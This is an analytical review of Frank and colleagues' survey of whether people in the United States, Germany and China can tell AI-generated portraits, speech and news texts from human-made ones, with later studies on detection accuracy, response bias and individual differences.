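# Frank et al.'s survey of whether people in the United States, Germany and China can detect AI-generated media

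## What did the study ask, and how was it carried out?

Between June and September 2022, eight researchers at four German institutions asked 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China to judge whether images, audio clips or short news texts came from a human or a machine. Average accuracy was between 46% and 59%, depending on the country and the medium, which is little better than guessing. The paper, *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* by Frank, Herbert and colleagues, appeared as a preprint in December 2023 and at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, an academic computer security conference, in May 2024.

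The survey concerns AI-generated media, meaning images, audio or text produced by a machine-learning model. People often call such media deepfakes when they can pass for real recordings or photographs. Criminals and propagandists had used deepfakes well before the survey began. Frank and colleagues mention a fraud in which someone imitated a chief executive's voice and took $243,000 from a British company, and a fake video in which Ukraine's president appeared to tell his forces to surrender. Computer scientists had responded by developing many programs that detect forgeries automatically, but had paid much less attention to how well people can detect them unaided.

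Frank and colleagues saw two weaknesses in earlier studies of how well people detect AI-generated media. Most covered a single medium, usually images, and many used small samples or convenience samples, made up of whoever is easy to reach. In *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (2021), for example, Müller, Pizzi and Williams had visitors to a website compete against a detection program at spotting fake speech. They analysed the 472 players who finished at least ten rounds. More than half of these rated their own IT experience at 4 or 5 out of 5, and only 105 were native speakers of English, the language of the clips. Such a group is a poor basis for conclusions about a country's population. Some earlier research was much larger, such as a set of online experiments on video deepfakes with 15,016 participants, which Müller and colleagues cite. But according to Frank and colleagues, no single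 study had yet covered several media and several countries.

Frank et al. asked whether people can identify state-of-the-art AI-generated media, and which demographic factors (such as age and education) and cognitive factors influence how accurately they do it. They chose the United States, Germany and China because good generative models were available for these countries, they could recruit large enough samples there, and the cultures differ.

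The team preregistered the study by depositing their design, sampling plan and analysis plan with the Open Science Framework, a public archive, before collecting data. This lets readers check whether the researchers changed their plans after seeing the results. The team predicted that images would be the most convincing medium, followed by audio and then text. They report one departure from the plan. They had meant to run a full statistical analysis of both accuracy and the raw ratings, but dropped the regression on ratings for lack of space.

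### The stimuli

Each participant judged a series of stimuli (images, audio clips or texts). The researchers made the fake audio clips and texts themselves and took the images from an existing collection.

Frank and colleagues generated the fake speech with two neural networks. The first, Tacotron 2, turns written text into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy a sound carries at each frequency from moment to moment. Shen, Pang and colleagues (2017) designed it, in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions*, to take in a sentence as a string of characters and predict a new slice of the chart for every 12.5 milliseconds of speech. A spectrogram leaves out some of the information in a sound, so a second network, HiFi-GAN, reconstructs the sound wave. Kong, Kim and Bae (2020) explain in *HiFi-GAN* that it expands the spectrogram into the roughly 22,000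 values per second that make up the audio file. During training, other networks called discriminators are trained to distinguish its output from real recordings, while HiFi-GAN is adjusted to make them fail more often. This opposition is why such a system is called a generative adversarial network, or GAN.

Speech models of this kind imitate the voices in their training data, and the study used separately trained models for each language. The English ones learned from about 24 hours of one woman reading from seven non-fiction books. The Chinese ones learned from a Mandarin corpus by the Beijing company Databaker. For German, the team used the dataset from *HUI-Audio-Corpus-German* (Puchtler, Wirth and Peinl, 2021), which contains 326 hours of audiobook recordings by 122 volunteers. Puchtler and colleagues assembled it because good training data in languages other than English were scarce.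 The recordings vary in quality, which may bear on the fact that German audio had the highest accuracy in the study, 59%.

For each language, the researchers picked 15 clips at random from the dataset and used the models to generate speech with the same words. They used 15 other clips from the dataset as the human recordings, so participants did not hear the same sentence in both human and generated versions.

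The images were portraits. The fake ones came from StyleGAN2, a face generator that Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) developed at the chip company Nvidia and described in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*. Like HiFi-GAN, StyleGAN2 was trained by setting a generator against a discriminator. According to Scientific American, the generator started from random pixels and used the discriminator's feedback to improve until the discriminator could no longer distinguish fake faces from real ones.

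Frank and colleagues took their faces from an existing collection by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid, who had produced 400 synthetic faces, balanced across gender, age and four ethnic groups, and checked that they had plain backgrounds and no obvious flaws. Nightingale and Farid then looked for a real counterpart to each face among the 70,000 photographs in StyleGAN2's training data. They used a separate neural network to convert every face into a list of 4,096 numbers and took the photographs with the closest lists as candidates. They then picked the best match by eye, considering posture, expression and accessories such as glasses. Frank and colleagues used 16 of the resulting pairs, balanced for gender and ethnicity. In *Synthetic faces*, Nightingale, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) had already tested what appears to be the same collection on 315 workers from the online job marketplace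 Mechanical Turk, who performed close to chance at telling the real faces from the synthetic ones.

The texts were short news articles. The real ones came from National Public Radio (NPR) in the United States, Tagesschau in Germany and the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) in China. The fake ones came from the Davinci version of GPT-3, an OpenAI large language model that continues a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The team followed a method from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. They showed the model two complete news articles, each with a title, a summary and a main text. Then they gave it only the title and summary of another real article, and the model wrote the main text. They penalised repetition to keep the model from copying the summary word for word.

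The team collected 30 real articles per country, ten each from business, national and international news, and generated up to five fakes for each. From this pool they randomly selected 15 real and 15 fake texts, balanced by category and length. The texts were meant to be 90 to 100 words long in English and German and 130 to 140 characters long in Chinese. A clean-up program corrected spacing, punctuation and date formats without changing the meaning. One English fake reports a magnitude 7.3 earthquake off Fukushima, including the number of households without power and a later revision of that number. Each fake was based on a real headline and summary, so a machine-written article could still be largely true. Participants had to judge whether a text was written by a person or a machine, not whether the news in it was false.

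GPT-3 could write in English, German and Chinese, but according to Frank and colleagues, English made up 93.69% of the documents in its original training set and Chinese only 0.16%.

Only the image fakes had been screened for visible flaws, so participants saw good StyleGAN2 images but a random sample of the audio and text that the researchers' models produced. If people do worse on images than on audio, this selection may be part of the reason, and the study cannot separate its effect from that of the technology. "State of the art" also needs a date. The papers behind the four generators appeared between 2017 and 2020, and Frank and colleagues note that diffusion models, a newer family of image generators, almost completely replaced GANs during their study.

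### One participant's session

Participants first read about the purpose of the study and gave consent. The software then randomly assigned each person to images, audio or text, and they were shown or played only that medium. Next, they answered standard questions about age, gender and education, and one question about how much they knew about deepfakes, with five possible answers.

Participants in the audio and text groups judged 30 stimuli and those in the image group judged 32, in an order that varied from person to person. They rated each on a seven-point scale from -3 ("definitely non-human") to +3 ("definitely human"), with 0 for "unsure". Half of the stimuli were AI-generated. The researchers told participants that they would encounter both kinds, but not in what proportion. Frank and colleagues describe no practice round or feedback, whereas Müller and colleagues gave players the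 right answer after every round, and Nightingale and colleagues began with a short tutorial.

After the last stimulus, participants filled in five questionnaires, again in random order. These measured media literacy, holistic versus analytic thinking, generalized trust (readiness to trust people in general), political orientation, and cognitive reflection (the tendency to check a first intuition). The researchers wanted to see whether any of these traits correlated with correct answers. They wrote the English and German versions of the survey, their university's department of East Asian studies wrote the Chinese one, and native speakers translated some questions back as a check.

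The main outcome is accuracy, the share of all stimuli, real and AI-generated, that a participant labelled correctly. Half the stimuli were AI-generated, so guessing gives 50% accuracy on average (the chance level), and answering "human" every time gives exactly 50%.

The paper does not state how the researchers treated a rating of 0 (unsure) when they computed accuracy from the seven-point scale, but the published figures suggest that they counted it as "machine". One table counts only ratings from +1 to +3 as "human". Treating every other rating as "machine" gives accuracies within 0.4 percentage points of the reported ones for all nine combinations of country and medium. If the researchers did this, an unsure answer was marked correct for AI-generated media and wrong for real media. This would have little effect on overall accuracy if participants were unsure about both kinds equally often,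 but the separate accuracies for each kind would make participants look somewhat better at detecting fakes, and worse at recognising real media, than they were. This remains an inference, because the figures would match equally well if the researchers had left the 0s out of both the table and the accuracy calculation.

The researchers had little control over the conditions in which participants took the survey at home. The survey firm could not supply accurate information on participants' devices, and most people in the audio group did not say what they had listened on. A synthetic voice may be easier to detect through good headphones than through a phone's speaker, but the researchers could not tell from their data whether it was.

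### Who took part, and what "representative" means

The word "representative" in the paper's title refers to a quota sample, in which a survey firm recruits people until the sample matches the population's known proportions, for example of age and gender. Lightspeed Research, part of the market research company Kantar, recruited the participants from panels of people who take online surveys. It charged €2.70 per completed survey and did not tell the researchers how much of that the participants received. A quota sample is clearly better than a sample of a website's visitors but weaker than a random draw from the population, because people who join survey panels may differ from other people in ways that the quotas do not cover, such as how much time they spend online.

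The team removed everyone who failed an attention check, a question that simply told participants which answer to select. This left 1,001 people in the United States, 1,000 in Germany and 1,001 in China. Two further rules then cut the 3,002 respondents to 2,609. The researchers dropped people whose total time fell outside the 95% interval for their country and medium, and people who gave every stimulus the same rating. The final sample had 822 Americans, 875 Germans and 912 Chinese, or about 290 people for each combination of country and medium. (Two press releases from May 2024, Koltermann's *New results in AI research* (2024) for the research centre CISPA and CASA's *New Findings from AI Research* (2024) from Bochum, give the Chinese figure as 922. That is a misprint, since the three numbers would then add up to 2,619, and both releases put the total at 2,609.)

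The exclusions removed 18% of the American respondents, 12.5% of the Germans and 9% of the Chinese. The time rule should remove only about 5% of each group, so most of the excluded Americans had probably given the same answer throughout, although Frank and colleagues do not break the numbers down. The study's design means that people who do this score 50%, so leaving them out moves average accuracy slightly away from chance. It also removes the most extreme cases of response bias, the tendency to favour one answer whatever the stimulus.

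Frank and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully meet their quotas. The gap was widest in China, where only 23 of the 912 participants (2.5%) were 65 or older, compared with 26% in each of the other two countries. Two thirds of the Chinese sample had a high level of education, compared with 54% of the American sample and 32% of the German sample. The American sample also included only 27 people with little education.

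Frank and colleagues defend their samples by arguing that people mostly encounter AI-generated media online, so an online panel still reaches the relevant group, and that their statistical models account for age and education. The first argument is reasonable for claims about internet users, but it doesn't make the Chinese sample representative of China, and many older people are online too. The models help more, but the Chinese sample includes only 23 older adults across the three media, which is very little data for estimating how that group performs. The German sample, with 229 people aged 65 or over and 119 with low education, best supports claims about a whole adult population.

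The quotas also applied only to the participants, not to the media they judged. The media were 16 pairs of faces from one generator, 30 short articles per country in the style of a single news outlet, and 30 clips of read-aloud text per language. All were presented without the context in which people would normally encounter them, such as a social media profile or a phone call.

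## Could people tell AI-generated media from human-made media?

Participants mostly could not tell the two apart. In the United States and China, average accuracy was within 2.5 percentage points of chance (50%) for all three media. The German results were further from chance, some above it and some below.

| Average accuracy | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 50.57% | 59.15% | 51.73% |
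| Images | 48.58% | 45.90% | 49.93% |
| Text | 51.50% | 54.48% | 52.45% |

Much of the difference between participants' scores also looks like luck. If everyone had tossed a coin for each of 30 stimuli, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 9 points, with roughly two thirds of people scoring between 41% and 59%. Frank and colleagues report standard deviations of 9.4 to 11.8 points in eight of the nine groups, so these groups probably contained few people with real skill. The exception is German audio, where the standard deviation was 14 points and some listeners seem to have been much better than others.

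### A lean towards "human"

Frank and colleagues write that most participants were guessing, but the guesses showed a strong response bias toward "human." Participants in every group rated most stimuli as human, although only half were. The share rated as human was 70% to 78% in the United States, 59% to 79% in Germany and 55% to 68% in China, depending on the medium and on whether the stimulus was real.

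The American audio group shows how such a bias can produce a score near 50%. These participants rated 73.67% of the real clips as human, but they also rated 72.20% of the AI-generated clips as human, so they labelled only 27.80% of those correctly. Since the two kinds were equally common, overall accuracy is the average of the two success rates: (73.67 + 27.80) / 2 = 50.7%, close to the published 50.57%. Either success rate alone would give a misleading picture of how well the participants could tell the two kinds apart.

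Psychologists use a measure called sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), to separate ability from response bias. It starts from two numbers, the share of real stimuli that people rated as human and the share of AI-generated stimuli that they rated as human. Each share is converted to a z-score, the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area below it. Then

d′ = z(real rated human) − z(AI-generated rated human).

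For American audio, d′ is 0.63 − 0.59, or about 0.04. A value of 0 means that people cannot tell the two kinds apart, and a negative value means that they judged AI-generated stimuli to be human-made more often than they did real ones. Frank and colleagues published the percentages in the next table but not d′, so the last column is calculated from their group figures.

| Group | Real, rated human | AI-generated, rated human | d′ |
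|---|---|---|---|
| US audio | 73.67% | 72.20% | 0.04 |
| German audio | 76.91% | 58.93% | 0.51 |
| Chinese audio | 58.14% | 54.93% | 0.08 |
| US images | 74.23% | 77.70% | −0.11 |
| German images | 70.86% | 78.64% | −0.24 |
| Chinese images | 61.14% | 61.17% | 0.00 |
| US text | 72.70% | 70.28% | 0.07 |
| German text | 67.52% | 59.27% | 0.22 |
| Chinese text | 67.88% | 62.75% | 0.14 |

To give a sense of scale, a person with no response bias and a d′ of 1 would label 69% of stimuli correctly. With a d′ of 0.51, the German audio figure, the same person would reach 60%, and with the American 0.04 only 51%. So the Americans would have gained almost nothing by being more suspicious. They would have caught more AI-generated clips and rejected about as many more real ones. (Pooling the answers of people with different biases tends to pull d′ towards zero, so the typical participant may have been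 slightly more sensitive than these values suggest.)

According to the paper's abstract, participants in all countries rated AI-generated media of all types as "more likely to be human-generated." This means more likely to be made by a human than by a machine, which was true of all nine groups. The phrase is easy to misread as a claim that AI-generated media seemed more human than real media, which clearly happened only with images in the United States and Germany.

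The paper also gives average ratings on the scale from -3 to +3, but these are inconsistent. One table puts the average for real audio clips at 1.60 in the United States and 0.99 in Germany, a gap of 0.61, while another puts the gap between the same two groups at 0.03. The percentages and accuracy scores agree with each other, so they are safer to rely on.

### Similar scores, opposite mistakes

American and Chinese listeners had almost the same accuracy for audio, but they made different mistakes. The Americans correctly identified 74% of the real clips and 28% of the AI-generated ones, while the Chinese correctly identified 58% and 45%. The Chinese listeners rated clips as human less often, so they caught more fakes but also mistook more real recordings for fakes.

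Frank and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly when they compared pairs of countries. They built a statistical model of how likely people in each country were to label real and AI-generated media correctly, allowing for traits such as age. For each comparison, they drew 20,000 pairs of estimates from the model and counted how often each country scored higher. German participants scored higher than Chinese participants in 99% of draws for real audio, but in only 39% for AI-generated audio. For images, Chinese participants scored higher in 95% of draws for AI-generated faces, and German participants in 83% for real ones.

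Chinese participants may have been more suspicious, but a group that often answered "unsure" would show the same pattern, because those answers do not count as "human".

Accuracy on audio and text is also hard to compare between countries. Participants in all three judged the same faces, but the audio and text were in their own language and came from different models or news outlets, so a difference in accuracy may come from the people or from the stimuli. Frank and colleagues take the similar totals as a sign that AI-generated media in English were not as far ahead of media in other languages as machine learning researchers tend to believe. The text results give this some support, since Chinese readers were only one point more accurate than Americans even though very little of GPT-3's training data was in Chinese. The team also suggests that Germans may have done slightly better on text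 because German training text was scarce, but the Chinese result makes that less convincing.

### Why German audio was easier

People did clearly better than guessing only on German audio, where their accuracy was 59%. Frank and colleagues suspect that the German fakes were worse. The clips sounded more "robotic" and noisier to them than those in the other languages, though they call this evidence anecdotal. They also note that the survey's instructions were almost identical for all media, so a mistake in the set-up should have affected images and text too.

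The percentages fit this explanation. German listeners recognised real clips about as often as Americans did (77% against 74%), but they rated only 59% of the AI-generated clips as human, against 72% in the United States, so most of their advantage came from the fakes. The German participants were not better judges in general, since they had the lowest accuracy of the three countries on images. The German speech model was also trained on volunteers' recordings of uneven quality. Even so, many Germans did not hear the difference, and accuracy fell steadily towards chance with age.

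German audio also affects the comparison between media. The team correctly predicted that images would be the most convincing medium, but concluded that audio, not text, was the least convincing. They suggest this may be because a speech model has to reproduce an exact sentence with a believable voice, pitch and rhythm, whereas a language model can continue a news summary in many equally good ways. Another possible reason they give is that GPT-3 was far larger than the speech models and was trained on far more data.

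These reasons are plausible, but the result they are meant to explain is weak. Averaged over the three countries, accuracy was 53.8% for audio and 52.8% for text. Without Germany, the order reverses, to about 51% for audio and 52% for text. Frank and colleagues argue that AI-generated audio was easier to identify even without the German clips, but they base this on how often people were right about fakes, which rises whenever people answer "human" less often. Chinese participants answered "human" less often for audio, and their d′ was lower for audio (0.08) than for text (0.14).

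### Why people did worse than guessing on faces

Accuracy below chance means that people picked up on some difference between real and AI-generated faces but drew the wrong conclusion from it. German participants rated 79% of the AI-generated faces as human and only 71% of the photographs.

Random differences in who took part are unlikely to explain this result. With about 290 people in a group, they would typically move the average by only 0.7 points, and the German average is 4.1 points below chance. The selection of faces could explain it, because everyone judged the same 32 pictures, and a few odd-looking real photographs or unusually good fakes would lower everyone's score.

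Other research makes that less likely. Nightingale and Farid, who created this set of faces, had already found that people performed near chance on it. *AI-synthesized Faces Are Indistinguishable from Real Faces and More Trustworthy* (2022) reported this result and also found that people rated the synthetic faces as more trustworthy. The image part of Frank et al.'s 2022 survey is therefore mainly a replication, though it adds evidence from Germany and China, and from survey panels rather than workers on an online job marketplace.

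Several other teams have found that people judge synthetic faces to be more realistic than photographs, an effect researchers call AI hyperrealism. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, describe this as a common result for StyleGAN2, which generated the faces in the survey. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Miller and colleagues explain that synthetic faces seem more average, more familiar and less memorable than real ones. Viewers notice these qualities but take them as signs of a real person. If this is right, looking harder for the same cues would not help unless people learned to treat a very ordinary face as a reason for doubt.

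### Do the results hold for newer generators?

Frank and colleagues warn that their conclusions will go out of date because generative models change so quickly. The 2022 survey used pre-screened faces, and people often did better on other images from the same period, so the history of image detection is a little more complicated than a simple decline as models improved.

*Human vs. AI* (2024) cites earlier studies of AI-generated images in which average accuracy ranged from 49% to 61%. In *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), accuracy was at the upper end of that range. Participants recognised 66.9% of real photographs and mistook 44.2% of AI-generated images for real ones. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.58, higher than in any of the nine groups in the 2022 survey.

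A much larger dataset comes from an online Microsoft quiz that showed players 15 random images from stock photo libraries and various AI models. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 players and found an overall success rate of 62%. According to the technology site TechSpot, players did best on images of people, at 65%. But the most convincing fakes included images from GANs, an older type of generator that includes StyleGAN2. These fooled about 55% of viewers, partly because they contained fewer of the details that image generators tend to get wrong. The 62% therefore does not contradict the 2022 survey, since players who could often spot images from newer systems had trouble with the older kind of fake face.

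In a passage that appears in PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025), Roca and colleagues write that their results, including the 62% figure, probably overestimate people's current ability because developers keep releasing more realistic generators.

Figures from the research organisation Epoch AI suggest that they were right. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports that American adults identified images from early versions of Midjourney, a popular image generator, about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. Near-chance performance on images in 2022 seems to have depended on the use of carefully selected portraits, but it now appears to hold for AI-generated images more widely.

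However, the 54% is not directly comparable with the survey's 48.58% for American participants. The rate at which people spot AI-generated images is hard to interpret without knowing how often they mistake photographs for AI. Americans in 2022 spotted only 22% of the AI-generated faces, largely because they rated most pictures as human. The fall from 71% to 54% is more informative than either number alone.

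Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found almost the same figure in a small web experiment. In 233 rounds of 20 images each, 165 people averaged 53.76% accuracy. Pavão made the AI-generated images with Midjourney version 7, using captions of real photographs as prompts, running each prompt several times and keeping the most realistic results. Like the 2022 survey, this experiment tested selected fakes, so it cannot show how people would do on unselected ones. Pavão defends the choice by arguing that people who post such images online also pick the best. The participants came mainly through personal and professional networks and probably knew more about AI than most people, which makes their low score more striking.

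In Pavão's results, accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%, which shows how much a score can depend on the choice of pictures. Participants also showed almost no response bias. They were right about 55.76% of real photographs and 51.78% of AI-generated images, so they answered "real" only about 52% of the time. The strong lean towards "human" in the 2022 survey may therefore not be a fixed habit. People may have become more suspicious since then, or a game called "Real or AI" may invite suspicion. Either way, the weaker bias came with little gain in accuracy, as one would expect if people have few usable clues.

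All these figures describe people without special training. Training may help them detect AI-generated faces. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* that Australian researchers trained participants to recognise such faces, in some cases almost perfectly.

### Evidence across images, text and voice

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), the broadest recent overview, covers 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and concludes that people in general do not distinguish AI-generated from human-made content reliably better than chance. The studies differed so much in their methods, media and participants that Ramos did not calculate a pooled estimate, so there is no average accuracy to compare with the 2022 figures. The review is also incomplete, because Ramos searched a single database and screened only the 1,200 most relevant of 22,541 records.

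Some of the studies gave more than one result, so there are 34 estimates. Ramos calculated a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) for each estimate.

| Medium | Estimates | Interval entirely above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 3 | 3 |
| Images | 7 | 3 |
| Text | 24 | 2 |

People seem able to identify AI-generated voices, sometimes images, and hardly ever text, but many of the text studies were tiny. In one, six athletes and coaches judged training plans and were right 67% of the time. Ramos used the number of judges as the sample size, and with six judges the interval runs from about 30% to 90%. A study that small could have shown that people beat chance only if they were almost always right. The larger text studies are better evidence, and their results are mixed. A group of 151 consumers identified fake restaurant reviews with 53.2% accuracy,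 while 576 Hungarian readers correctly judged whether a human or AI had written short narratives 66% of the time.

In the image studies, too, detection depended heavily on the generator. In one, 104 adults identified 63.7% of AI-generated images overall, but only 29% of those from a model called FLUX.1-dev. In another, 166 American adults did worse than chance at identifying AI-generated faces, much as participants had in 2022.

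The voice results fit the 2022 finding that audio was the least convincing medium, and they support it more firmly than the survey's own data, which depended heavily on the German clips. But there are only three studies, and beating chance can mean very little in practice. The strongest result, 75.4%, came from 36 Korean listeners. The largest study had 294 participants and tested clones of particular people's voices, whereas the 2022 survey used the voices of audiobook and corpus readers. Participants' accuracy in the largest study was statistically above 50%, but the researchers still concluded that people are poorly equipped to identify such clones.

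## Did age, familiarity with deepfakes or thinking style predict who did better?

Age clearly predicted who did better only among Germans who judged audio. Trust, cognitive reflection and familiarity with deepfakes were all associated with how people answered, but had little relation to how many answers were right, because people who did better on AI-generated media tended to do worse on real media. Later studies have found that some people are better than others at detecting AI-generated faces, though apparently not because they know more about AI.

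### The statistical model

Frank and colleagues used a regression, a model that estimates how an outcome varies with people's characteristics. The outcome was the number of stimuli a participant labelled correctly, and they analysed real and AI-generated stimuli separately. In simplified form, the model is

Y ~ Binomial(N, p)

log(p / (1 − p)) = country + education + age + a × time + b × trait

N is the number of stimuli of one kind (15, or 16 for images), Y is how many of them the participant labelled correctly, and p is the participant's chance of labelling each one correctly. The first line treats the judgements as independent, each with probability p of being correct. The second line makes p depend on the participant's country, education and age, on the median time they took per stimulus, and on one personal trait, such as trust.

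The left side of the second line is the log-odds of a correct answer. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a probability of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, while 75% has odds of 3 and log-odds of about 1.1. The coefficient b is the change in the log-odds when the trait rises by one unit. With a coefficient of 0.1, a one-unit rise in the trait increases a probability near 50% by about 2.5 percentage points.

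The model is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient, not just one best estimate. It is also multilevel, so data from one country influence the estimates for the others. The researchers sorted participants into 17 five-year age groups and assumed that neighbouring groups behave more alike than distant ones, so data from one age group also influence the estimates for others. The estimates for the few older Chinese participants therefore depend partly on data from other participants.

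Frank and colleagues tested each trait in a separate model. They point out that adding a variable to a regression can hide a real relationship or create a false one, so researchers need a theory of how the variables are connected before combining them. The precaution is reasonable, but it leaves open whether, for example, trust and media literacy are separate influences or two measures of the same tendency.

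The published ranges are probably too narrow, because the equation has no term for an individual's inclination to answer "human", and people of the same age, education and trust score surely differ in this. The team also estimated 54 trait coefficients without correcting for the number of tests. They argue that multilevel Bayesian models avoid the problem of multiple testing. Such models do so by pulling extreme estimates towards the average, but the model in this study did this for countries and education levels, not for the trait coefficients.

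### Age and education

Among Germans judging audio, the model's predicted accuracy fell steadily with age, from 68.58% for the youngest participants to 50.99% for the oldest. The next clearest trends were much smaller drops, from 47.23% to 44.15% for Germans judging images and from 53.28% to 50.50% for Chinese participants judging text.

Education mattered even less. Better-educated Germans did slightly better on audio, but the plausible ranges for the education levels overlapped. For text, the model predicted best when the researchers left education out.

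Frank and colleagues conclude that "demographic variables matter—until they do not." They argue that some groups notice the flaws in poor fakes more than others do, but that once the flaws disappear, everyone guesses and the groups score alike. The second claim is almost true by definition, since no trait can predict success at a task that nobody can do. The first rests largely on German audio, the only case in which participants could detect much. The survey also doesn't explain why older Germans did worse. Hearing loss, less experience with synthetic voices or different listening equipment could be the reason.

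Another study did find that younger participants were better than older ones at detecting AI-generated audio, though age made much less difference for images. *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces* (Chow, McGugin and Gauthier, 2025) describes this study of 1,276 people by Cooke and colleagues (2024).

Age may matter for images too when the fakes are easier to detect. Högemann and colleagues (2025), whose study Ramos reviewed, used photorealistic images of landscapes, buildings and interiors. The odds of correct detection fell with age, but education, gender, use of AI tools and work in the media had no significant effect. Participants detected well over half of the AI-generated images, so the result fits the idea that age matters when people can detect the fakes. However, if the age result covers only AI-generated images, older participants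 may simply have answered "real" more often.

### Trust, cognitive reflection and familiarity

Frank and colleagues expected reflective people to do better because they would rely less on gut feeling. The study's reflection test has three problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

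The table shows the coefficients for the three traits that mattered in all three media. A positive number means people with higher scores labelled that kind of stimulus correctly more often. The last column adds the two published coefficients.

| Trait | Medium | Real | AI-generated | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized trust | Audio | 0.16 | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| | Images | 0.11 | −0.11 | 0.00 |
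| | Text | 0.09 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Cognitive reflection | Audio | −0.14 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| | Images | −0.22 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| | Text | −0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Familiarity with deepfakes | Audio | 0.85 | −0.68 | 0.17 |
| | Images | −0.36 | 0.22 | −0.14 |
| | Text | −0.30 | 0.18 | −0.12 |

In every row, the trait helped with one kind of stimulus and hurt with the other. The American audio group, for example, was right about 73.7% of real clips and 27.8% of AI-generated ones. One standard deviation more trust adds 0.16 to the log-odds of being right about a real clip, raising them from 1.03 to 1.19 and accuracy to 76.7%. It subtracts 0.11 from the log-odds for an AI-generated clip, lowering them from −0.95 to −1.06 and accuracy to 25.6%. Overall accuracy rises by less than half a percentage point. The coefficients are averages over the three countries, so this is an illustration and not a finding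 about Americans. More trusting listeners answered "human" more often but were hardly any better at hearing the difference.

The sums are small for all three traits. If a trait only makes people more likely to answer "human", it raises the log-odds of being right about real stimuli and lowers the log-odds of being right about AI-generated ones by the same amount, so the two coefficients cancel out. Anything left over is a change in sensitivity (d′). The largest sum in the table, 0.17, would take an unbiased guesser from 50% to about 52% correct. Frank and colleagues did not publish uncertainty ranges for these sums, so the smaller ones may be just noise.

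The traits therefore mostly shifted response bias. The paper's abstract correctly describes them as influencing participants' decisions, but the conclusion overstates this as an effect on the ability to tell human from machine-generated media. Frank and colleagues do recognise that the effects counteract each other, and attribute this to participants mainly guessing.

The coefficients for different traits can't be compared directly by size. The researchers measured trust in standard deviations but treated reflection and familiarity as ordered categories. If they followed the textbook they cite for this method, the coefficients for reflection and familiarity each span the full range from the lowest score to the highest. Trust would then have a larger influence, relative to reflection, than it appears to in the table.

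Reflective people were more sceptical in all three media, but reflection did little to help them tell real from fake. Frank and colleagues cite research on deepfake videos of politicians in which reflective viewers were better at noticing implausible content but no better at noticing technical flaws such as badly synchronised lips. This may explain why reflection helped so little here, since a portrait or a short audiobook excerpt contains no claims to check.

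People who said they knew more about deepfakes detected more AI-generated images and texts but also rejected more real ones. With audio the pattern reversed, and the effect was much larger: a coefficient of 0.85, which more than doubles the odds of being right about a real clip. It is hard to see why the same knowledge would make people suspicious of faces and articles but trusting of voices, and the paper offers no explanation. The plausible range for the audio coefficient is also wide, from 0.48 to 1.53, and most participants rated their knowledge near the bottom of the scale, so the estimate rests on few people at the top. The audio result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

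These traits also do not offer a simple explanation for why Chinese participants answered "human" least often. Those participants had the highest average scores for reflection (1.49 problems right out of three, against 0.49 in the United States), which is consistent with fewer "human" answers, but also the highest for trust, which should have led to more.

### Media literacy, values and holistic thinking

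The media literacy questionnaire had four parts, covering technical skill and critical thinking in both using and making media. The results do not suggest that more media-literate people were better at detecting AI-generated media. People who rated themselves as more skilled at using media were better at recognising real faces (0.22) but worse at recognising AI-generated ones (−0.23), so the two effects almost cancel out. People who said they think critically about the media they make tended to answer "human" in all three media.

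The team measured political values with an index that separates "materialist" priorities, such as order and stable prices, from "postmaterialist" ones, such as free speech, and treated materialist values as more conservative. The paper's discussion section describes materialist participants as worse at identifying forged images, which contradicts its table and results section, where they were better at this (0.26) and worse at recognising real photographs (−0.41). They were worse at identifying fake audio and text. Adding the figures for fake and real items gives a negative sum in all three media, so materialist participants may have been slightly less accurate overall, but the largest sum, −0.15, amounts to about two percentage points.

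Frank and colleagues also measured holistic thinking, a tendency to attend to context and relationships more than to single objects. Earlier research associates this style with East Asia, so they predicted a difference between Western and Asian participants, but they did not find one. The Germans had the highest average score. None of the coefficients was larger than 0.05.

### Are some people better at detecting AI-generated faces?

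Participants' scores on the survey's images varied little more than they would have if everyone had guessed. That could mean nobody has any skill at detecting fake images, or that these particular faces had too few clues for skilled people to use.

Chow and colleagues describe an earlier study, by Miller and colleagues (2023), that points to real differences between people. The average d′ for AI-generated faces was −0.49, but individuals ranged from about −2 to about 2. People near −2 must see a clear difference between AI-generated and real faces, but they tend to mistake each kind for the other.

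Chow and colleagues tested whether such differences last. Their test had 75 pairs of faces, each with one photograph and one image from StyleGAN, the family of generators that the 2022 survey also used. Participants saw each pair for 1.5 seconds and then chose the real face. This format removes response bias, because even someone inclined to call every face human has to pick one. The researchers tested 250 American adults, and 100 of them took the test again a week later. Their two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.70, which is far higher than guessing would produce.

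Experience with AI did not predict who did well, and neither did age, although nobody in the sample was older than 45. In a second study with another 250 people, general intelligence did not predict it either. Object recognition, the ability to distinguish visually similar things, did. Chow and colleagues measured it with invented objects. Once they took object recognition into account, face recognition did not improve the prediction. Object recognition explained only 14% to 23% of the differences in scores, after allowing for measurement error.

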